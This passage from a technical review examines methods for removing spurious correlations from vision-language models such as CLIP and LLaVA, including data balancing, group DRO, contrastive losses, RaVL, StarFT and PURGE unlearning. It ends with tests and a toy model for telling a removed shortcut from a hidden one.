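$$\big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\big|\le\epsilon_R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\big|\le\epsilon_D$$

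for every attribute and occupation, with small tolerances $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$. If $\pi_k$ is one half and the tolerances are zero, women make up half of the weighted data and also half of the weighted data about pilots. This is the condition for a cue to carry no information about the label, applied to many cues and labels at once.

Many weightings may satisfy the constraints, and sometimes none does. Leaving out an optional term for the quality of each example, M4 therefore minimises

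$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q-\eta)^2\big] + V\cdot(\text{total violation of the constraints}), \qquad \mathbb{E}[q]=\eta .$$

The first part keeps the weights close to their average $\eta$, and $V$ sets how strictly to enforce the balance. The program works through the data one example at a time, raising the penalty for constraints that the weighted data still violates. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then used the weights to decide which pairs to keep, and could satisfy the constraints while keeping 90% of the data. The loss is far greater on Waterbirds, where making the groups equal in size leaves less than 5%.

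Balancing the data reduced two kinds of bias, but its timing affected them differently. The first was a general tendency to favour "man" or "woman" for pictures that show no evidence of either. This depended on the data used last, even if that was only for the final tenth of training. The second was the link between gender and occupations, which changed slowly, in proportion to how much of the training used balanced data, whether that came first or last. Perhaps a small shift in two text vectors can correct a general preference, while a link with many occupations involves many more of the model's weights. The second result matters more for spurious correlations, and it is discouraging for brief fine-tuning. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

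They also tried to balance gender against related things that a language model had suggested, such as computers and briefcases. They reasoned that a cockpit looks like machinery, so a model could link pilots with men through machinery even if the data about pilots were balanced. The extra constraints reduced the general preference for one gender but strengthened the links between gender and occupations, probably because M4 could not satisfy all the constraints at once. Trying to balance every background and object that might become a shortcut could therefore make some biases worse.

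The models could still tell men from women, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how well the models did so.

Balancing improved classification on average but made retrieval worse. Both effects seem to have occurred because M4 removed mostly pairs with people in them, and neither has much to do with shortcuts. ImageNet and similar tests contain few people, so training on more objects improves results on those tests. People appear in more than 40% of the COCO retrieval data, so the removed pairs included examples useful for retrieval.

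In response to the concern about retrieval, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a SigLIP model on ten billion examples, after discarding pairs whose image and text matched poorly. Their bias test gives the model one picture of a man and one of a woman, and the model picks which person has a given occupation. The table gives the largest difference across occupations between how often the model picks the man and how often it picks the woman.

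| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Gender difference, FairFace photographs | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Gender difference, UTKFace photographs | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Gender difference, MIAP photographs | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, correct caption in the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO, correct image in the top five | 73.4% | 73.7% |

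The losses in retrieval are gone, so balancing need not harm a good model. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues credit the better data and architecture, but this experiment also used ten times as many training examples, and any of the three could be responsible. The improvements in accuracy are small and have no error ranges. Most of the bias remained. A difference of 29.9 means the model still picked one gender about 65% of the time and the other 35%, compared with 69% and 31% before.

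### Very small groups and inferred labels

The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images. Delzer and Bender tested groups as small as eight training images, using ResNet-18 image classifiers with no language component and no pretraining, trained on sets of 800 images. In the symmetric version of each set, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of the images, and each of the two minority groups had eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, only one group was that small. The follicle set, which kept its natural bias, had 93 training images in its smallest group.

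Equal group weights would reduce one of the symmetric sets from 800 images to an effective sample of about 63, by the same formula as before. A balanced set for refitting the last layer contained 32 images.

The study applied last-layer retraining and Group DRO to the biased classifiers, first with the true group labels and then with labels inferred by SpRAy. SpRAy makes a heatmap of what the classifier used in each image and clusters similar heatmaps. A person then decides which clusters reflect a shortcut. The study did not test JTT. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with a dash where SpRAy produced no usable labels.

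| Dataset | Before | Last layer, true labels | Last layer, inferred labels | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| Smile with watermark, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| Smile with watermark, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | – | 42.7 | – |
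| Blond hair with gender, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | – | 39.4 | – |
| Blond hair with gender, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | – | 43.0 | – |
| Cancer cells with hospital, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | – | 53.9 | – |
| Cancer cells with hospital, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 57.5 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Follicle type with size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 59.3 |

Last-layer retraining did little or nothing on four of the nine sets. Delzer and Bender point out that the classifiers had usually memorised all 32 images before refitting began, so the loss was already almost zero. The method worked well on the follicles, where the classifier started with 81.6% accuracy on the refitting images. Delzer and Bender refitted on training images to give every method the same data, although Kirichenko and colleagues advise against this. The comparison therefore understates how well last-layer retraining can work with images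 held back for it.

Group DRO was better on most of the sets, probably because it could change the whole network and use all 800 images. It also started from networks that had already fitted their training data, although its inventors intended it to be used from the start of training. On the symmetric squares it raised accuracy on the minority groups but lowered it on the majority groups.

Inferring the labels was itself difficult. SpRAy was almost perfect on the squares, where the cue was the brightness of the background, but failed completely when the cue was gender. In the symmetric smile set, only six of the 30 training and validation images it assigned to one minority group belonged there. On the cancer cells, it sometimes picked out a black bar that happened to appear in a few images. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender outlined the clusters by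 hand. They already knew what the cue was, and this step would be harder for someone looking for an unknown shortcut.

In the table, Group DRO surprisingly reached 40.8% on the symmetric smile set with badly inferred labels but 4.8% with the true ones. The most likely explanation is chance in choosing the final model. With two validation images per group, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right half the time has a one-in-four chance of getting both right. Delzer and Bender found that validation accuracy often predicted test accuracy poorly for this reason.

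Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates new images for the small groups, had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But Bender helped invent the method, and it again used a teacher model trained on balanced data.

CLIP might do better than these classifiers with eight examples per group, because its encoder has already learned from hundreds of millions of images and would not have to learn what a bird looks like from 800 images. But a better encoder doesn't help a developer choose the final model. With two validation images per minority group, the developer could not tell whether CLIP had been corrected or had classified those images correctly by chance.

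## Retraining with a loss that names the spurious cue

Unlike reweighting, a loss can directly specify what the model should ignore, for example by penalising similarity between a patch of water and the word "waterbird". Such a loss requires the name or location of the cue, which can come from an object detector, clusters of image regions or a language model.

### Setting the cue apart from the class

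Yang and colleagues look for candidate cues with OWL-ViT, a detector that can search for any object a user names. They give it a long list of everyday objects that excludes the classes themselves, then rank the detected objects by the gap in accuracy between images with and without each object. A person judges the ranked objects. In one case with a large gap, CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder recognised can openers 45.2 percentage points more often when a can was in the picture.

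They then fine-tune CLIP with its usual contrastive loss plus several terms of one form. For an example with embedding $a_i$, the set $P$ holds examples that should lie close to it and $Q$ holds examples that should lie far away:

$$\ell_i(P,Q) = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot a_p/\tau}}{\sum_{p'\in P}e^{a_i\cdot a_{p'}/\tau}+\sum_{q\in Q}e^{a_i\cdot a_q/\tau}} .$$

The terms differ in what they compare:

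- The class image term pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away.
- The class language term does the same with text prompts, such as "A photo of a waterbird".
- The spurious image term pulls together images with the same value of the cue, such as a water background, and pushes away images with a different value.
- The spurious language term does this with text.

The main experiments use both class terms and one spurious term. The image version needs a cue label for every training image. The language version avoids that labelling but relies on CLIP already linking the cue's name to its appearance. Yang and colleagues expect this to fail for rare or specialised cues.

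Pulling together images with the same background makes the background easier to detect in the embeddings, but the purpose is presumably to give birds and backgrounds separate directions, so that the background no longer affects the comparison between "waterbird" and "landbird". If so, the method suits a VLM, which may still have to answer questions about the background.

Both encoders stay frozen, and training changes only the projections into the shared space. These are the results on Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second:

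| Method | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 44.9 / 90.8 | 34.0 / 88.5 |
| Standard training | 54.4 / 93.5 | 58.1 / 96.8 |
| Group DRO | 73.7 / 83.3 | 90.8 / 94.1 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning, no extra terms | 77.1 / 81.3 | 89.7 / 97.2 |
| With class terms and spurious language term | 77.5 / 84.7 | 89.7 / 97.1 |
| With class terms and spurious image term | 77.5 / 83.2 | 90.5 / 96.9 |

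Contrastive fine-tuning with no mention of the background achieves nearly all of the gains in worst-group accuracy that Yang and colleagues emphasise, which are 23 and 32 points over standard training. The extra loss terms add 0.4 points for the ResNet-50 and at most 0.8 for the ViT. The ResNet-50 also loses about nine or ten points of average accuracy compared with standard training, although the paper's summary describes the average as unchanged. Yang and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy peaked on the validation set, so even the language version depended on some group labels.

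The heatmaps give the extra terms more support. Yang and colleagues measure how well the heatmap for the true label overlaps the bird, $o_{\text{true}}$, and how well the heatmap for the other label does, $o_{\text{other}}$. Their score is

$$\frac{o_{\text{true}}}{o_{\text{true}}+o_{\text{other}}} .$$

For the ResNet-50's worst group, landbirds on water, the score is 0.128 after plain contrastive fine-tuning and 0.587 with the spurious image term. The low score doesn't necessarily mean that the plain model relies on the background. That model scores 0.885 and 0.929 on the two groups of waterbirds, and its "waterbird" heatmap covers the bird while its "landbird" heatmap doesn't, whichever bird is in the picture. A model that treated "landbird" as the absence of waterbird features could produce this pattern without using the background.

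With two labels, such a model averages about 0.5 over the groups, so the average score is a fairer measure. That average rose from 0.510 to 0.654 for the ResNet-50 and from 0.687 to 0.716 for the ViT. So the extra terms probably directed the ResNet-50 towards the right evidence, even though its accuracy hardly changed.

On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on two classes at a time. For pacifiers and water bottles, worst-group accuracy on pacifiers rose from 30.8% to 96.2%, the same as with standard training. For can openers and letter openers, fine-tuning with the language term lowered average accuracy on can openers from 86.4% to 73.9% and worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 68.0%. Most of the other methods also did worse than the untouched model. Yang and colleagues point out that can openers vary a lot in design, that there were few images of each design, and that their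 metal parts look like the metal of a can. This resemblance makes it hard to separate the cue from the class.

### Using image regions

*RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) needs neither the list of objects nor the human judge. It starts from a fine-tuned contrastive VLM and a validation set with class labels, and has a discovery stage and a mitigation stage.

Discovery works as follows:

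1. Divide each validation image into regions, such as quadrants or boxes that a detector proposes.
2. Embed each region with the model's own image encoder and group similar regions into clusters. One cluster might contain flowers and another butterflies.
3. For each cluster, take the misclassified images that contain it, from classes where its presence goes with lower accuracy. Find the region in each image that best matches the wrong label, and compute how often that region belongs to the cluster. Discard the cluster if the share is below 25% for every class.
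4. Rank the remaining clusters by how much accuracy differs between images with and without them.

For the ranking, let $p_{\text{in}}^y$ and $p_{\text{out}}^y$ be the accuracy on images of class $y$ with and without the cluster, and let $n_{\text{in}}^y$ and $n_{\text{out}}^y$ be the numbers of such images. The score is

$$G=\sum_y w_y\,\big|p_{\text{in}}^y-p_{\text{out}}^y\big|, \qquad w_y=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}}^y,n_{\text{out}}^y)}{n_{\text{in}}^y+n_{\text{out}}^y}.$$

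The weight is 1 if half of the images contain the feature and 0.04 if only 2% do, so a few unusual images can't move a cluster to the top of the ranking.

To test this stage on models with known shortcuts, Varma and colleagues built 620 fine-tuning datasets. Some had a red rectangle that usually accompanied one digit or item of clothing, and others had a natural pairing from COCO, such as people and couches. They fine-tuned two CLIP models on each dataset with three random seeds and kept the 654 models that had clearly learned the intended shortcut. In the top-ranked cluster, 61.8% of the ten most typical regions contained the true cue.

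The paper calls this a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, but that baseline was a random ordering of the regions, which scored 21.2%. The other four discovery methods did no better than random on average. The comparison is more informative for the 168 models with the strongest shortcuts, where RaVL reached 91.1% and the detection method of Yang and colleagues reached 42.0%. Varma and colleagues gave RaVL and the other methods ground-truth boxes around the objects in COCO, which a user might not have.

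RaVL's discovery step was also applied to existing models. CLIP ViT-B/16 was 48.2 points better at recognising fast-food restaurants when the picture included a shop sign. It is debatable whether this is a shortcut, since a sign may be as fair a clue to a restaurant as yellow is to a taxi. Unless a person judges which cues are spurious, RaVL could train a model to ignore useful evidence. PubMedCLIP's use of metal clips in patients' clothing to identify an enlarged heart is a clearer case of a shortcut.

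In the mitigation stage, RaVL uses the clusters to mark suspect regions in the training images and takes class labels from the captions. For image $i$ with label $y_i$, let $R_i$ be its other regions, $S$ all the suspect regions in the batch, $f(r)$ the embedding of region $r$ and $g(y)$ the text embedding of label $y$. Write

$$\sigma(r,y)=e^{f(r)\cdot g(y)/\tau}, \qquad m(R,y)=\max_{r\in R}\sigma(r,y).$$

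The two new terms are

$$L_R^i=-\log\frac{m(R_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j}m(R_i,y_j)+\sum_{s\in S}\max_k\sigma(s,y_k)},$$

$$L_A^i=-\log\frac{m(R_i,y_i)}{m(R_i,y_i)+\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}m(R_j,y_i)+\sum_{s\in S}\sigma(s,y_i)} .$$

$L_R$ falls when the best-matching non-suspect region of an image matches the right label better than it matches the wrong ones. $L_A$ falls when that region matches the right label better than regions from images of other classes do. Both losses rise if a suspect region resembles a class label. They take the maximum over the non-suspect regions so that only one has to match, since a picture of a butterfly may also contain leaves. The total loss gives CLIP's contrastive loss a weight of 80% and the new terms 20%. Training updates the image encoder and leaves the text encoder frozen.

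Varma and colleagues report mitigation results only for COCO, and only for the 106 settings where discovery had worked, meaning that more than 80% of the top ten regions contained the cue.

| Method | Worst group, ResNet-50 | Worst group, ResNet-101 | Worst group, both | Overall accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contrastive fine-tuning | 36.0 | 27.6 | 31.0 | 64.6 |
| The same, with small groups upsampled | 38.0 | 37.5 | 37.7 | 66.7 |
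| Group DRO with contrastive loss | 29.6 | 32.1 | 31.1 | 68.8 |
| Image terms of Yang and colleagues | 28.2 | 32.4 | 30.7 | 69.2 |
| RaVL | 38.6 | 42.2 | 40.8 | 70.2 |

The reported 8.2% improvement in worst-group accuracy is relative. The absolute gain is 3.1 points over upsampling, which uses the groups that RaVL discovered but not its new loss. For the ResNet-50, the gain is only 0.6 points. Knowing where the cue is seems to matter more here than the choice of loss. Worst-group accuracy on single regions improved more, from 52.8% to 58.5%, probably because the new loss terms act on region embeddings while the classifier uses the embedding of the whole image.

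Varma and colleagues found that training with the image terms of Yang and colleagues' loss did slightly worse than standard fine-tuning. This suggests that the earlier gains depend on the setting, but it isn't a full test of the method, since Varma and colleagues left out the language terms and trained the whole image encoder instead of the projections.

RaVL can't handle cues that aren't confined to a region, such as brightness or a person's gender. It takes little computing time. In ten trial settings, embedding the regions took 24.5 seconds on average, clustering and scoring took 3.4 seconds, and the new loss terms added 0.15 seconds to each training step.

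### Describing irrelevant attributes

Fine-tuning can create or strengthen a shortcut even if the new dataset was not built to contain one. In their 2025 paper on the *StarFT* method, Kim, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with the contrastive loss and then tested it on Waterbirds. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points for waterbirds on land and 4.9 points for landbirds on water, but rose slightly for birds on their usual backgrounds.

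StarFT is designed to prevent this without knowledge of the dataset. Kim and colleagues asked a language model for likely spurious correlations in image classification, and it listed general categories such as background, texture and resolution. They then asked for specific descriptions, including "mountains", "rough" and "blurred". During training, StarFT adds a randomly chosen description to each class prompt, giving captions such as "a photo of a dog in the mountains".

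The new loss term keeps the model's response to these captions close to that of the original CLIP. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, $s_j$ the embedding of altered caption $j$, and $c(i)$ the class of image $i$. The probability that the model assigns to caption $j$, considering only captions of other classes, is

$$q_{ij}=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k:\,c(k)\neq c(i)}e^{x_i\cdot s_k/\tau}} .$$

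With $\tilde q_{ij}$ for the same probability in the original model, the term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$L_{\text{Star}}=\frac1N\sum_i\sum_{j:\,c(j)\neq c(i)}\tilde q_{ij}\log\frac{\tilde q_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

Suppose the original model gives a photograph of a cat on a hillside a only slightly higher similarity score with "a dog in the mountains" than with "a dog on the beach". This loss term rises if fine-tuning widens that gap. The term leaves out captions of the true class so that the model can keep learning what a cat looks like. Its weight starts at 0.5 and falls steadily during training. Training updates both encoders.

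| Model | ImageNet | Mean of four shifted ImageNet sets | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 25.9 | 87.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 27.1 | 85.6 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning (FLYP) | 82.6 | 60.6 | 21.5 | 87.2 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 63.7 | 27.1 | 89.5 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 | 40.2 | 90.1 |

The ImageNet figures are for CLIP ViT-B/16. No model in the table was trained on Waterbirds. CaRot is the most useful comparison because it also keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, but without naming any cue. On the shifted ImageNet sets, which include sketches and other unusual pictures, StarFT is only 0.7 points ahead of CaRot. Naming the cues seems to matter much more on Waterbirds, where StarFT leads by 13.1 points in the worst group.

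The new term compares the model with the original CLIP, so it can stop a shortcut from growing but doesn't push the model to do better than CLIP. Something else must have helped raise worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 40.2%. The model may have learned better bird features from ImageNet, while the term kept fine-tuning from tying those features to backgrounds. A change in how readily the model answers "waterbird" could also have contributed. Worst-group accuracy before any fine-tuning was 25.9% here, 34.0% and 44.9% for the two models that Yang and colleagues tested, and 70.1% for waterbirds on land in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*. Different encoders account for some of that range, and the choice of prompts probably does too.

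### Unlearning in generative models

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* takes the approach to generative VLMs. Its method, PURGE, trains a model to keep some answers and forget others, mostly to questions of the form "Is there a boat in the image?" There are three ways of dividing the data:

| Version | Examples to retain | Examples to forget | Time to build from COCO |
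|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE-D | The object with its background masked out | The background with the object masked out | 4 h 20 min |
| PURGE-H | Original or edited images that the model answers correctly | Images that it answers wrongly | 9 h 56 min |
| PURGE-M | The object without its usual cue | The cue without the object | 16 h 55 min |

PURGE-D needs an outline of each object and treats everything else as background. PURGE-H also needs the outlines, because it erases the object from each image and fills the gap before querying the model again. It then sorts the images by the model's mistakes, which may not involve a shortcut. PURGE-M is the most specific about the cue, because it uses SpurLens, a procedure from Hosseini and colleagues, to find the one that affects the model most.

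The paper compares three losses. Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training raises the probability of the answers to retain, while a second term lowers the probability of the answers to forget:

$$L_{\text{GA}}=-\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\log P_\theta(y\mid x)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\log P_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The second term has no lower limit, so training can go on pushing long after the unwanted answer has become improbable, and damage the model. The KL-regularised version replaces the first term with a penalty for departing from the original model's answers on the examples to retain. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the first term and changes the second to

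$$\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\log\!\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),\qquad r=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model. Compared with gradient ascent, this multiplies the push on each example by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The factor is 1 at the start and approaches zero as the answer becomes less likely. With the paper's setting of $\beta=0.1$, it falls slowly and is still about 0.67 when the probability has dropped to a thousandth of its original value. NPO therefore acts much like gradient ascent at first and differs mainly in stopping eventually. It gave the best results in most tests.

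The experiments used LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with about 8,000 examples to retain and 8,000 to forget for each version. Training adjusted the language model through small added matrices and, in the first two models, the projector, which converts image embeddings into input for the language model. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so it kept whatever it had learned about cues.

PURGE's largest gains are in reporting fewer absent objects. With PURGE-M and NPO, the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 41.2% to 11.3%. Training the language model without the projector lowered it only to 29.1%. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, LLaVA's captions covered 74.1% of the objects, up from 61.0%, so it didn't reduce these errors by describing less. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 98.1% with randomly chosen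 absent objects. However, before retraining, LLaVA scored better (77.6%) on POPE's adversarial questions, which ask about objects that often accompany the visible ones. Those questions should have been harder if LLaVA had depended heavily on which objects usually appear together.

A fall in hallucinations doesn't have to mean less reliance on the cue. The paper gives accuracy for images with and without the object and with and without the cue, and from these figures one can calculate the recognition and hallucination gaps that Hosseini and colleagues defined. The table shows them in percentage points, before and after PURGE-M with NPO:

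| Model | Recognition gap | Hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 8 → 6 | 13 → 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5 → 7 | 12 → 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −1 → −3 | 11 → 10 |

Retraining made LLaVA more accurate on every kind of image, but the cue affected its answers about as much as before. In images that showed the cue without the object, LLaVA wrongly reported the object 68% of the time before retraining and 41% after. In images that showed neither, the rate fell from 55% to 30%, so the gap only narrowed from 13 percentage points to 11.

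These are different photographs from the COCO training split, so other differences between them could mask a change in reliance on the spurious cue. PURGE does better on Causal-HalBench, which compares original images with edited ones. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about objects that fit the context differed by 4.5 points between original and edited images before training and by 1.7 points afterwards.

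The same figures rule out the possibility that PURGE-M taught LLaVA to answer "no" whenever it saw water. A model could satisfy the loss that way, because every example to forget contains the cue and no example to retain does. But it would then miss boats on water, and LLaVA's accuracy on images with both object and cue, which were in neither training set, rose from 60% to 83%.

PURGE-D caused the clearest decline, lowering LLaVA's F1 score on AMBER's questions about relations between objects from 69.6 to 57.2. A relation often involves what surrounds an object, so training on isolated objects and empty backgrounds may have weakened the model's ability to judge relations. PURGE-D was still the best of the three at not reporting an object in images where it was missing. PURGE-M did better on most other tests and raised the relation score to 78.4.

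The automatic editing was imperfect, particularly for PURGE-H. A separate detector confirmed that the object was gone in only 80.1% of sampled PURGE-H images, although the researchers found no faults in the images they inspected by hand. Small differences between versions are weak evidence, because the main results come from single training runs and the paper reports LLaVA's score with PURGE-M on MM-SPUBENCH as both 71.9% and 78.3%.

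For CLIP on Waterbirds, PURGE-M reached 79.6% on the worst group and 90.9% on average. Yang and colleagues' method scored about two points lower on the worst group and at least six points lower on average. But PURGE trained CLIP's whole image encoder, and the comparison figures are identical to those Yang and colleagues reported for training only the projections. Training more weights could explain some of the difference.

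### Supervision, cost and side effects

| Method | Information about the cue | Weights that change | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A person picks it from a detector's list; the image version also needs cue labels | CLIP's projections | Running the detector and judging its output |
| RaVL | None in advance, but it needs class labels for validation | CLIP's image encoder | Under half a minute of discovery in small trials, and slightly slower training |
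| StarFT | General descriptions from a language model | Both of CLIP's encoders | Comparing altered captions with the original model |
| PURGE | Object labels or outlines; PURGE-M also uses a language model and a detector | Projector and added matrices in generative models; image encoder in CLIP | About 4 to 17 hours to divide COCO, on two H100 processors |

Less supervision usually means less control over what the model learns to ignore. StarFT needs the least supervision, but its list of spurious cues is generic and would probably not include a hospital's border markers. RaVL can find a marker that nobody expected, but it can also wrongly flag a restaurant sign. A person could check RaVL's top few clusters in minutes, adding the human judgment that Yang and colleagues recommend.

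The method that changes only CLIP's projections takes the least compute to train, but it still did harm, as the can openers show. StarFT has the broadest evidence that the model keeps its other abilities, because Kim and colleagues tested it on several datasets not used in training. Varma and colleagues measured accuracy only on the classes in each fine-tuning task. With the PURGE-M version of PURGE, fewer than 1% of LLaVA's answers on three benchmarks went from right to wrong. But those benchmarks all concern hallucination or misleading cues, so they would not reveal whether the model had become worse at other tasks, such as reading a document.

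### Low-rank fine-tuning and new shortcuts

The small matrices that PURGE adds to the language model are an example of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns an addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, rank 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Because so few weights change, LoRA might seem too limited to do much harm.

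In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) inserted extra tokens, such as dates, country names or scraps of web code, into the training texts of a particular class and then fine-tuned language models with LoRA. One token per text was enough to control the model's predictions. Larger models and longer training did not prevent this.

A higher rank made the model rely more on the shortcut when little spurious text was injected, but made it more robust when a lot was injected. One plausible explanation is that a very low-rank update can capture only a few patterns. It may miss a faint cue, or learn a strong one instead of the real task. A higher rank would then add the cue in the first case and the real task in the second. If this is right, no rank is safe in general, and a developer can't choose one in advance without knowing how strong the cue is.

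These rank results come from text-only models. CLIP-style models were robust when Mateos Salles added class-linked marks to images, which Mateos Salles attributes to the contrastive loss. Bleeker and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this robustness, since numbers that appeared only on the images did not harm CLIP.

But the models that Varma and colleagues trained with CLIP's contrastive loss are strong evidence that this loss does not generally protect against spurious cues. Their captions for the digits and clothes never mentioned the red rectangle. Judging by the number of models they kept, the rectangle became a shortcut in 43 of the 100 synthetic datasets for one CLIP model and in 54 for the other. They trained the whole image encoder without LoRA, so any protection seen with LoRA may come from its smaller update, a weaker cue or more varied classes, and not from the loss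 alone.

Mateos Salles tested generative VLMs by putting examples with a spurious mark into the prompt, and the models didn't adopt the shortcut. That test doesn't change any weights, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would teach them the shortcut. Fine-tuning LLaVA with LoRA on biased data trains a language model, the kind of network in which the study found the problem, so the shortcut could form there even if the vision encoder stays frozen.

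## What separates a removed shortcut from a hidden one

A frozen encoder also limits what retraining can undo. If only the later layers change, the encoder's output contains as much information about the water behind a bird as before. The model may still stop using the water to identify the bird, and its worst-group accuracy may rise by 30 points, but these changes don't establish whether the shortcut has been removed or only hidden.

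A shortcut is hidden if the model no longer uses it on the current test but does so again with another prompt, another task, a stronger cue or more training. It is removed if none of these changes makes the model use it more readily than a comparable model that never learned it. The comparison is necessary because almost any model will learn a shortcut that helps on its training data, so relearning alone doesn't show that the shortcut was only hidden.

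### Four tests

| Test | What the tester does | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Measures accuracy in each group on images where the cue doesn't predict the label | The model does about as well when the cue misleads as when it helps | Opposite errors can cancel, and strong core features can outweigh a cue that the model still uses |
| Counterfactual pairs | Changes only the cue and counts the answers that flip | The cue doesn't decide the answer to this question on these images | Other questions, other wordings and stronger cues |
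| Transfer | Repeats the pair test with new prompts, related tasks and stronger cues | The correction holds beyond the setting that produced it | Traces that further training could build on |
| Relearning | Trains the model and a control on biased data and compares how fast reliance rises | The model has no head start | Other training data, learning rates and choices of layer |

Worst-group accuracy belongs to the balanced test, so a paper that reports nothing else has gone no further than that.

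The transfer test matters especially for contrastive VLMs, because their text encoder produces a new classifier for every set of prompts. The difference between the text vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird" is not the same as the difference between those for "duck" and "pigeon", so a correction that makes the first difference insensitive to water may leave the second sensitive to it.

For the relearning test, let $T_{\text{retrained}}$ be the number of training steps after which the retrained model's reliance reaches some fixed level, say 20%, and let $T_{\text{control}}$ be the same number for the control. The head start is then

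$$H = \frac{T_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the shortcut came back no faster than a model without it would first learn it, and a value of 5 means that it came back five times as fast. If the shortcut came from fine-tuning, the control is easy to make by fine-tuning a copy of the same pretrained model on balanced data. A control is much harder to make if the shortcut came from pretraining. OpenAI's CLIP did worse on waterbirds over land even before fine-tuning, and a CLIP that never linked birds with scenery would have to be pretrained separately on different data.

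### A toy model

A model with two features is enough to show how the tests can disagree. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. For each image, the encoder outputs a core feature $c$, which follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and a cue $z$, which is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. The final layer computes

$$S = a\,c + b\,z$$

and answers "waterbird" if $S$ is positive. Suppose that the two labels are equally common, that the background agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the training images, and that the noise in $c$ has nothing to do with the background. Bayes' rule then gives

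$$\ln\frac{P(y=1\mid c,z)}{P(y=-1\mid c,z)} = 2c + z\,\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Logistic regression fits exactly this form, so with plenty of data it learns $a=2$ and $b=\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. If the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, $b$ is 2.94. On balanced data, $b$ is zero.

| | Final layer fitted to biased data | Refitted to balanced data | Fitted to biased data again |
|---|---|---|---|
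| Weight on the bird, $a$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight on the background, $b$ | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 |
| Accuracy when the background agrees | 99.3% | 84.1% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy when it disagrees | 31.8% | 84.1% | 31.8% |
| Answers that flip with the background | 67.5% | 0% | 67.5% |

The refitted model passes the balanced test and the pair test perfectly, although its accuracy can't exceed 84.1% without the background because the core feature is noisy. But fitting a new final layer to biased data restores the old $b$ in full, because the encoder still outputs $z$. If the encoder output only $c$, retraining the final layer alone could not restore $b$ with any data.

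By the definition above, the toy model's shortcut was removed rather than hidden, even though the cue is still there. A model that never learned any link between birds and water could have an encoder with the same two outputs. Fitting its final layer to the biased data would also give a $b$ of 2.94, and just as quickly, so the refitted model has no head start over it.

A head start appears if the biased training also changed the encoder. Suppose it enlarged the cue, so that the encoder now outputs $\gamma z$. With a final-layer weight $w$ on that output, $b=\gamma w$, and gradient descent on the loss $L$ gives

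$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\gamma\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -\gamma^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

If $\gamma=3$, the shortcut initially returns nine times as fast as it would with an encoder that never enlarged the cue. Refitting the final layer on balanced data makes $b$ zero but does not change $\gamma$, so neither the balanced test nor the pair test would distinguish the two encoders.

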